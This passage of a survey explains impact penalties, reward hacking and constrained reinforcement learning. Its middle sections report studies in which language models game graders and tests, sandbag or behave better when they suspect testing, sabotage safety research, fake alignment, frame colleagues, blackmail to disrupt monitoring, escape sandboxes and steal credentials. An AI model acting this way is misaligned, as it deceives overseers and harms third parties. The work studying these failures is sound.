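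### Few tests on language-model agents

Agents that use software often cause side effects. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests that an automated search had adjusted until a weaker agent did damage. One agent, asked to merge two files with a script that could safely run more than once, met the request by emptying one of the original files. Leading agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in 15.2% of runs on office tasks, the agent made a change the user had not authorized. Neither benchmark tests an impact penalty.

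Few recent studies test the penalties themselves, and the closest tests on language models depend on a component that recognizes harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces AUP's Q-values with scores from five small language models, each judging one ethical concern, such as honesty. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of the least harmful available action. A program raises the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, after a violation and lowers it after a safe step, so nobody has to guess it. The table shows results from a text adventure game.

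| Target violation rate | Actual rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |

The automatic weight works only if something detects each violation afterwards. It also controls an average rate, so Overman and Bayati consider it less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

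*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested two language models in the gridworld with the box. The models planned routes, reviewed the results and rewrote their own instructions. When they received only the reward, both typically pushed the box into the corner, for a hidden score of 35. When they also received a warning after each dangerous step, both typically found the detour and scored 43. The warning did not explain the danger, but it was based on the hidden score, so somebody had already defined the harm.

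### Change is not the same as harm

An impact penalty can discourage the wrong things. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste the plant releases. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight $\lambda$ doesn't help, because a low weight permits the toxic reaction and a high one shuts the plant down. The penalty can also discourage beneficial changes, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at no extra cost.

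Supporters of impact penalties can reply that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so an unplanned change is more likely to be bad than good. Turner and his co-authors also have the more limited aim of keeping the correct goal achievable until the designer has fixed a faulty reward. Preserving options serves that aim even if some of the changes it prevents would have been harmless. A designer who knows roughly what matters can also choose auxiliary goals to match. For example, an agent that has learned to handle vases and to clean would be penalized for breaking vases and making messes.

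This is a good reply for broken vases and trapped boxes, where the harm is mostly lost options. It is weaker when a harmful action and a harmless one change the world equally. In one task from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a user asks the agent to forward an email, but there are two with the same subject. Forwarding the wrong one is no harder to undo than forwarding the right one. For the penalty to distinguish them, the designer would have to think in advance to add an auxiliary goal about who should read which email.

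## When the agent exploits the reward

All of these methods depend on a reward or penalty that somebody defined, and an agent can sometimes score well on it without doing what that person wanted, which is called reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions an agent in a boat-racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. The Road Runner agent that died at the right moment to repeat an easy level is another example. Language models now find similar shortcuts when developers train them to write software, and some of these do real damage.

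### Why a better optimizer can do worse

Suppose the delivery robot's reward comes from a sensor in the customer's parcel box. For almost every policy, the reward equals the true value of the trip, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. But 1 policy in 1,000 makes the robot shake the box, so the sensor records several deliveries. That policy earns a reward of 12 but delivers nothing. The robot tries some number of random policies and keeps the one with the highest reward.

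| Policies tried | Chance of finding the flaw | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 12.0 | 0.0 |

The reward is wrong for only one policy in a thousand, and a robot that searches a little does well with it, but one that searches harder will almost certainly choose that policy. The designer can't detect the problem from the reward, which rises with each row of the table.

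Real training can follow the same curve. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments from 2018 and 2022 in which the agent's reward and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. In the 2022 work, Pan and colleagues wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings, and agents hacked them in five. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a method that estimates where true performance peaks, so that developers can limit optimization at that point. Finding the peak presumably requires a separate measure of what the designer wants.

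### When one reward can stand in for another

Call the reward the agent receives the *proxy*. Skalse and colleagues define a proxy as hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the expected return. Switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ would then look like progress to the agent and be a loss for the designer.

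One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, at least if the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. Any difference in proxy reward is then at least 1, and the omitted kitchen can cancel that difference in the owner's reward but not reverse it.

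This fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The first earns 1 on the proxy and the second earns 0.5, but their true values are 1 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite MDP where the agent can use any policy, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is linear in how often it visits each state and takes each action there. If these visit counts are treated as the coordinates of a point, each reward has a direction in which the return rises fastest. Unless the two directions are identical, an agent can raise one return and lower the other by slightly changing its action probabilities.

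Potential-based shaping passes this test because it changes every policy's return by the same amount, but very little else passes. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy doesn't help, since that set still includes policies that can be varied slightly in any direction. For a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward, but the designer would still have to find it.

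This makes it hard to write a short, safe reward by hand. A reward for delivering parcels leaves out falls, flowerpots and everything else people care about, so some policies will always deliver more parcels but be worse overall. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will invariably be hackable with respect to broad human values, and that writing down those values may be intractable.

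The theorem doesn't imply that training will find the bad policies. The definition also counts tiny differences and cases where the agent merely misses an opportunity. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it matters little whether its reward would encourage this. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets a positive result by comparing only two policies, the best one under the repaired reward and a reference policy. This guarantee is much weaker, but it covers the comparison that matters most to a designer with a working robot.

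### Rewards that language models write

A designer who can't write a good reward might ask a language model to write one. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a model reads a description of a small grid world and writes a reward function in code. An agent trains with it briefly, and the model uses the results to revise the function up to three times. The table shows how often agents completed three of the tasks, averaged over ten runs.

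| Task | Original reward only | First attempt | After revisions | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key and open a door | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Find a key in a corridor of rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

The first reward functions failed in two main ways. Some got the environment wrong, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Others gave small rewards so often that these outweighed the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps earned 1. The agent walked in circles and completed the key-and-door task about 5% of the time.

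Revision helped with both faults, but much of the improvement came from including a list of common mistakes in the prompt. When the first attempt also had that list, revision had no statistically clear advantage in any of six comparisons. On the lava task, the agent did worse even with the revised rewards than with no added reward.

People still had to supply that list, an accurate description of the environment and, most importantly, a measure of success separate from the reward. The program flagged possible hacking when the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. This check still gave false alarms. In a small test with three runs, removing it increased success on the corridor task from 71% to 100%. Outside a grid world, there may be no reliable success rate to check against.

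### Language models that learn to cheat

Developers usually train language models on two kinds of automatic reward. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their preferences and scores new answers. For software, the reward comes from running tests on the model's code. Both rewards are proxies, and a capable model can find their flaws quickly. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, which include the box-pushing test, into text. Without any training on these tasks, leading models got high visible rewards but did worse on the hidden safety scores.

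In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that this kind of cheating can lead to broader misbehaviour. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, in its prompt or through synthetic documents added to its training data. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to those cheats. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in situations unrelated to coding. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

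Other groups have tried to reproduce the result with models whose weights are public. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used hard programming problems that a model could "solve" by, for example, ending the program before the tests ran. They then tested the models for misbehaviour in six scenarios. In one, the model could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the law. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system to monitor it. The table shows some of their most misaligned models.

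| Model | Source of information about cheats | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Average over six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | prompt | 18% | 1% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 32B | prompt | 27% | 7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | prompt | 4% | 18% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 7B | documents | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 32B | documents | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |

The models reliably learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats, even though it also included an instruction not to use them. The spread to other behaviour was much less consistent. Most of the 12.8% average comes from the 65% on a single test, and a comparison model that couldn't cheat also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat, and sometimes found new cheats in new environments, without becoming broadly misaligned.

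Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never did. Cheating can therefore spread to other misbehaviour, but this depends on the model and the training in ways nobody can yet predict.

### Evidence from larger models

In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were hackable. They consider the model a plausible stand-in for what normal training would produce without serious efforts to prevent cheating.

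In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key, even after describing the targets as real. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack. But the trained model seemed aligned whenever there was no obvious grader to satisfy, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself. This misbehaviour is narrower than that in the 2025 study, but in one way harder to deal with, because ordinary alignment tests barely detected it.

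In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model acts on its beliefs about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style and the company's leadership prefers the opposite, while the other learned the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of its developer's.

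The difference grew during a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. It was 86 percentage points in another model, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat, compared with 33 in the original model. The version of o3 from late in the run was also much more willing to break a promise if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what. A model like this may behave well only because it expects good behaviour to earn a high score.

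It is less clear how much reward hacking explains past incidents. Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises that were supposed to be offline. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept claiming it was in a simulation despite clear evidence to the contrary. Qi and colleagues tentatively call reward hacking a plausible risk factor for such incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for this biased reasoning, which did not become more common over the training runs it checked. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

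Newer models also cheat less on tests for cheating. The safety company Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios, with repeats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one example, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

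A model that rarely cheats in a test may cheat more often elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that when a sentence was added to a task saying it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from one task, but they suggest that evaluators may increasingly measure how a model behaves when it believes it is being tested.

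Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, said in November 2026 that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Sock Puppets* (Field, 2026) reports the concern that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano described a Claude agent that posted malicious code on a public site, then created a fake user to persuade the human maintainer to accept it. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

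### Remedies that change the reward

The most direct remedy is to fix the flaw in the reward. When Jose and Stastny repaired the faulty tests in their coding environment, the model had no cheats to learn and did not become misaligned. But someone has to find each flaw first, and Anthropic reports that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that adding more terms to the reward can make the problem worse, since each one gives the agent something else to exploit.

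Developers can also make flaws less profitable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found that a reward-model score works best when it has an upper limit, rises quickly at first and then levels off. (They call this reward shaping, but it isn't potential-based.) Their method, Preference as Reward, subtracts a reference score $r_{\text{ref}}$ and applies a sigmoid:

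$$r' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

One way to reshape the reward is to use the estimated probability that a person would prefer the new answer to a reference answer. With a standard reward model, an answer that scores 2 points above the reference gets 0.88, and one that scores 8 points above gets 0.9997. Once an answer is clearly good, the model being trained gains almost nothing from a higher score. This matters because the reward model is most likely to be wrong at very high scores. In tests on Gemma2-2B, a small language model, this method consistently did better than the other reshaping methods.

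With a reference score of 5, the formula shrinks the advantage of shaking the box from 2 to about 0.006 for the robot with the faulty sensor. Shaking the box still earns the highest reward, so a robot that searches for long enough will choose it. The reshaping is more useful alongside another deterrent, such as a small penalty for unusual behaviour, which can now outweigh the advantage. The formula needs no human judgement beyond the comparisons used to train the reward model, but it can't correct those comparisons if people preferred the wrong answers.

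Another option is to train several reward models and combine their scores, for instance by using the lowest. An answer that exploits a mistake in one model may then get a low score from another. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) notes a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that such ensembles reduce but do not eliminate reward hacking. One would expect this if the models learn from the same human comparisons and share some mistakes.

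Developers can also penalize cheating when a program or another model detects it. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, a fixed penalty for breaking rules made a model cheat less. However, penalizing what a monitor flags can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it. People have to decide what counts as cheating, and they need a way to check for cheating the monitor misses.

### Remedies that change the learning

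The agent can keep the flawed reward if a constraint keeps it close enough to behaviour that people already trust. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), start from a proxy that is correlated with the true reward when the agent follows a trusted policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives their definition of reward hacking, which occurs when an agent that optimizes such a proxy ends up with less true reward than the trusted policy. This test is more practical than comparing every pair of policies.

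One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a controller learned to stop cars indefinitely on the ramps leading to a motorway. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the fact that the proxy matches the true reward in ordinary traffic reveals little about it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves:

$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

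Here $\pi_0$ is the trusted policy, $r$ is the correlation, and each $J$ is an average reward per step. Each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward under the trusted policy. The term $\chi^2$ measures how far the agent's visits to states and actions, $d$, differ from the trusted policy's visits, $d_0$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{(d(s,a) - d_0(s,a))^2}{d_0(s,a)}$$

To see why this works, we can split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part unrelated to it. An agent can raise its score on the unrelated part only by changing which states it visits, and $\chi^2$ limits how much it can gain that way.

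Suppose $r$ is 0.5, human drivers spend 0.01% of their time stopped on a ramp, and the controller spends half its time there. Then $\chi^2$ is about 2,500, and the proxy would have to improve by more than 43 standard deviations to guarantee any true improvement. If the controller stayed close enough to human driving for $\chi^2$ to be 1, an improvement of 0.87 standard deviations would be enough. The method therefore subtracts from the proxy, during training, a penalty for visiting states that are rare in human driving.

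RLHF commonly uses a related penalty, which discourages the language model from changing its word probabilities too much. A weak penalty doesn't stop cheating. Golechha and colleagues tried three strengths, including zero, and all four of their models still learned to cheat under most of these settings. A stronger penalty limits both hacking and improvement. People have to supply the trusted policy, and to use the bound they also have to estimate $r$, which means judging how well the proxy matches the true reward. If the trusted policy sometimes takes the delivery robot along the ledge, staying close to it won't prevent falls.

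*MONA* (Farquhar et al., 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", instead removes the agent's reason to plan multi-step cheats. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes later rewards back to earlier steps, so an agent can learn to do something useless now because it makes cheating possible later. Under MONA, the agent maximizes only the immediate reward plus an approval score, $r^I + r^A$. An overseer sets the approval score by estimating how much the action improves future prospects.

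Suppose the delivery robot can either loosen the sensor and on the next step collect a reward of 12, or drive on and then collect 10 for a real delivery. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, these first steps are worth 10.8 and 9 under ordinary learning, so the robot loosens the sensor. Under MONA, neither step earns immediate reward. An overseer who sees no good reason to loosen the sensor gives that step no approval, and the robot drives on. The overseer does not need to work out what the robot could have gained by loosening it.

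MONA prevents a cheat that earns reward in a single step, such as shaking the box, only if the overseer recognizes it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because single-step cheats are easier to deal with. The agent also can't learn a good long-term plan if the overseer doesn't see its value. Of all these remedies, MONA relies most on human judgement, since a person, or a model trained to stand in for one, has to assess every step.

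*Inoculation prompting* is meant to keep cheating from leading to other misbehavior, without preventing the cheating itself. During training, the developers tell the model that exploiting the grader is acceptable. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists several wordings, including a request to cheat whenever possible because this will help the developers understand their environments, and a statement that the model's only goal is to make the grading script pass. The likely explanation is that cheating teaches a model to be disobedient in general only when it goes against instructions.

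MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting was the most reliable of the remedies they tested against emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny confirmed the benefit in their own environment, where inoculated models cheated but scored about the same on misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat. They report that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in another environment. The method takes very little human effort because developers only add a few sentences to the prompt. But they have to add them to the right training tasks, the prompt can make the model learn to cheat faster, and the finished model still knows how to cheat.

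Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance, so that nobody would need to control the prompts in later training. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. After it learned to cheat, the model misbehaved more than models that had received no inoculation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. This happened even though the model had earlier spoken favourably of reward hacking, including under hostile questioning, which had suggested that the inoculation worked.

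## Limits on harm as constraints

A designer who uses a penalty has to put a price on harm, and an agent that can earn enough reward by causing harm will pay that price. In a *constrained MDP*, the designer sets a limit on harm instead. The designer defines a cost signal, such as 1 for each fall, keeps it separate from the reward, and chooses a budget $d$. The agent then has to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget:

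$$\max_{\pi\,:\;J_C(\pi)\,\le\,d}\; J_R(\pi)$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return and $J_C$ is the expected total cost, usually with the same discounting. This formulation suits designers who know how much harm they would accept but not what penalty would lead to that level.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer accepts 1 fall in 500 trips, so $d$ is 0.002 falls per trip. A robot that takes the short route on a share $q$ of its trips averages $q/100$ falls per trip, so $q$ can be at most 0.2. The best policy takes the short route 20% of the time and earns $0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 8 = 8.4$ per trip. As before, no fixed penalty reliably produces this mix, because the robot always takes the short route when the penalty per fall is below 200 and always takes the long route when it is above 200, and at exactly 200 the two routes are equally good.

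### Letting the price adjust

The most common way to train an agent under a budget still uses a price, but the program finds the price during training. It works with the *Lagrangian*, which charges the agent for any cost beyond the budget:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

The price $\lambda$ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy, and the program measures the average cost $\hat{C}$.
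2. The program updates the multiplier to $\max(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat{C} - d))$, where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises if the cost was over budget and falls if it was under.
3. The agent improves its policy with an ordinary learning algorithm, using the reward $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost of the step.

PPO-Lagrangian, a standard version, uses PPO for the third step. De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, show that many kinds of constraint amount to changes in the reward that the program adjusts during training. Their method can also limit how often an agent visits a state or moves directly from one state to another.

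Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 trips per round, $\eta$ is 1,000, and the price starts at 0. For simplicity, assume that the robot always finds the best route for the current price and falls exactly as often as expected. In each round on the short route it falls 10 times, which is 0.008 per trip over budget, so the price rises by 8. After about 25 rounds the price passes 200 and the robot switches to the long route. The price then drops by 2 per round until the robot returns to the short route for one round, which raises the price by 8 again. The robot then continues to spend one round in five on the short route, which is the right share.

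The robot has fallen about 250 times by the time it first switches, but the budget would have allowed only 50 falls. A larger $\eta$ would shorten this phase, but it would also make the penalty more sensitive to runs of good or bad luck.

### Why the right price may not give the right policy

For any nonnegative Lagrange multiplier, the highest achievable value of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best return within the budget, because a policy within the budget gets no penalty and may get a bonus for unused budget. The table shows these values for the delivery robot.

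| Price per fall | Best route | Value of the Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | short | 10.0 |
| 100 | short | 9.2 |
| 200 | either | 8.4 |
| 300 | long | 8.6 |
| 400 | long | 8.8 |

The lowest value is 8.4, which is also what the best policy within the budget earns. In many optimization problems these two numbers differ, by an amount called the *duality gap*. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero in constrained reinforcement learning if the rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit.

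Like the proof about hackable rewards, this one uses the fact that expected return and expected cost are linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are exactly the average of theirs. The best return is therefore a concave function of the budget, so each further cut in the budget lowers the best return by at least as much as the previous cut of the same size. This concavity rules out a gap. If the delivery robot always had to take the same route, only the long route would fit the budget, and the gap would be $8.4 - 8 = 0.4$. Paternain and colleagues also show that the gap stays small for a neural network that can closely approximate any policy.

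The theorem guarantees that a right penalty exists, and here it is 200. At that penalty, however, both routes score the same, so the penalty alone doesn't determine how often the robot should take each one. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a general problem. In its example, an agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base.

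Choosing between the two available moves at random solves the task, but no fixed reward weights teach the agent to do this. Suppose the designer gives the agent 1 for each step at the base and a fixed weight for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent moves to that region and never leaves. If both weights are exactly 1, all policies earn the same, so the reward doesn't favor the right one.

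The same problem affects training with a changing multiplier. The agent can satisfy the limits on average over training while switching between policies that each break them, as the delivery robot does. If the designer stops training and deploys the latest policy, the robot may take the short route every time.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the multipliers after training. During training, the agent learns how to act for every value of the multipliers. Afterwards, each multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on one requirement. They prove that the agent meets the limits in the long run with probability 1, and that its average reward is close to the best possible if the step size is small. In a test that required the agent to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement. A delivery robot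 trained this way would take the short route whenever it had taken the long one often enough.

Another option is to change the Lagrangian so that the final policy is the right one. The usual guarantees cover a mixture of all the policies from training, with one picked at random for each run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that a mixture takes a lot of memory to store and that any one policy in it may break the limit badly. In practice, developers deploy the last policy, which has no such guarantee. Lu and colleagues add a quadratic penalty for exceeding the limit. With a Lagrange multiplier of 200, this penalty breaks the delivery robot's tie. Increasing the share of short trips adds more reward than penalty below 20% and more penalty than reward above it, so 20% becomes the single best choice.

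The last policy provably approaches the best one if the agent solves each round's learning problem accurately enough. In a small grid world, an earlier Lagrangian method kept oscillating, while the new one settled smoothly. On larger simulated robot tasks, where the strongest proofs don't apply, the new method performed about as well as existing ones. This may be partly because neural-network policies usually choose actions at random and change gradually, so ordinary Lagrangian training can settle on a mixture by itself.

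### Other ways to keep to a budget

An ordinary multiplier reacts slowly because it only adds up past violations. *PID control*, a standard engineering technique, adds one term for how far harm currently exceeds the limit and another for how fast it is changing. The multiplier can then rise as soon as harm does, and fall before the agent becomes too cautious.

*Constrained policy optimization* (CPO) applies the cost budget at every update. It searches only policies close to the current one, estimates the reward and cost of each, and chooses the one with the highest estimated reward within the budget. If no nearby policy is within the budget, the update aims only to reduce the cost. Because the estimates are approximate, the actual cost can still exceed the budget.

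A third approach adds the remaining budget to the state, much as Jiang and colleagues' electric car tracks the charge it has used. If the delivery robot may fall once a week, it could take the short route until it falls and the long route for the rest of the week. This keeps every week within the limit, whereas a robot that meets the budget only on average could fall three times in one week and not at all in the next two.

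### What an average budget allows

A limit of 1 fall in 500 trips still allows 20 falls in 10,000 trips. That may be acceptable if a fall only scratches the robot's casing, but not if a fall would be catastrophic.

Frequent minor harm and rare severe harm can also have the same average cost. Suppose an agent breaks a parcel, at a cost of 1, on 1 in 100 trips along one route. On another route, it injures a pedestrian, at a cost of 100, on 1 in 10,000 trips. Both routes have an average cost of 0.01 per trip, so any budget on the average cost either allows both or rules out both.

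Designers can limit the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) instead, which is the average cost of the worst cases. For a random cost $Z$ and a fraction $\beta$ of worst cases,

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \min_t \left\{\, t + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(Z - t,\, 0)] \,\right\}$$

The best $t$ is the cost at which the worst cases begin. For the worst 0.1% of trips, the CVaR is 1 on the first route and 10 on the second, since one in ten of those trips injures somebody. But for the worst 1% of trips, it is 1 on both routes. The designer therefore needs a rough idea of how rare the disasters are to choose $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ also leaves fewer trips from which to estimate the CVaR.

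*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to the individual steps an agent takes, not to the total over a run. If $t$ is fixed, a limit on CVaR becomes an ordinary budget with a modified cost per step, $t + \max(c - t, 0)/\beta$. A standard algorithm such as PPO can therefore improve the policy while an outer loop adjusts $t$ and the multipliers. Paternain and colleagues' theorem applies for each fixed $t$, and Lee and colleagues extend the result to the full problem if some policy meets the limits with room to spare for every $t$ in a range around the best one.

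An agent can keep to a limit on average across situations and still be dangerous in one of them. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, trained agents to plan air strikes in a commercial wargame simulator. A mission counted as a violation if it lost a crewed aircraft, entered closed airspace or left an aircraft short of fuel, and the budget allowed violations on 5% of missions. One agent trained with CPO stayed within the budget overall, with violations on 3.4% of test missions, but they were all in one of the five scenarios, where the rate was 17%. An agent trained with a version of PPO-Lagrangian had violation rates of 3.9% overall and 19.5% in its worst scenario.

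Stricter limits can apply to the probability of a violation in each situation, to every run, or to every step. ASCPO, a method for limiting cost at every step, uses the mean and variance to estimate an upper bound on the largest cost in a run, and limits that bound. When Bagci and colleagues adapted ASCPO to their task, where a mission is a single decision, it did not learn. They caution that this may not reflect how it performs on the longer tasks it was designed for. A program can also enforce a limit at every step by blocking unsafe actions, if someone can write a rule that identifies them.

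None of these definitions by itself limits harm during training. Most describe the policy the agent should have after training, and an agent can stay within a budget from the start only if it already has some safe way to behave.

### The CRAX benchmark

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven ways of handling cost on eight simulated robot tasks, along with ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. In three tasks, a rolling robot has to reach goals, push a block or drive in circles while avoiding hazards. In the other five, robots have to run below a speed limit, crouch under a low ceiling, step around hazard zones, walk with some feet off the ground, or reach for a target without touching hazards.

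Each task has three levels of difficulty, which makes 24 tests. The agents trained for 500 million steps in each test, with ten random seeds per method. The researchers counted a method as safe in a test if its final policies had an average cost below 25 per episode. A method won a test if it earned the highest reward among the safe methods.

| Method | How it handles cost | Wins out of 24 | Tests in which it was safe |
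|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed price | 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a Lagrange multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the multiplier with PID control | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty weight after violations | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Limits the expected cost of each policy update | 6 | 83% |
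| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 3 | 58% |

No method was best in every respect. P3O performed best most often but exceeded the harm limit in more than a quarter of the tests, while PPOLag was almost always safe but often earned little reward. On the hardest version of the goal task, both stayed within the limit, but P3O earned a reward of 56.0 and PPOLag only 7.0.

PPOCost, which uses a fixed penalty, was safe in 88% of the easiest tests but only 25% of the hardest. At the hardest level, its average cost was 1.5 on the speed-limit task and 418 on the pushing task. Tomilin and colleagues used a penalty weight of 1 in every test, and tuning it for each task would probably help. PPOLag uses a multiplier, which makes that tuning unnecessary, and it kept its cost below 25 on both tasks.

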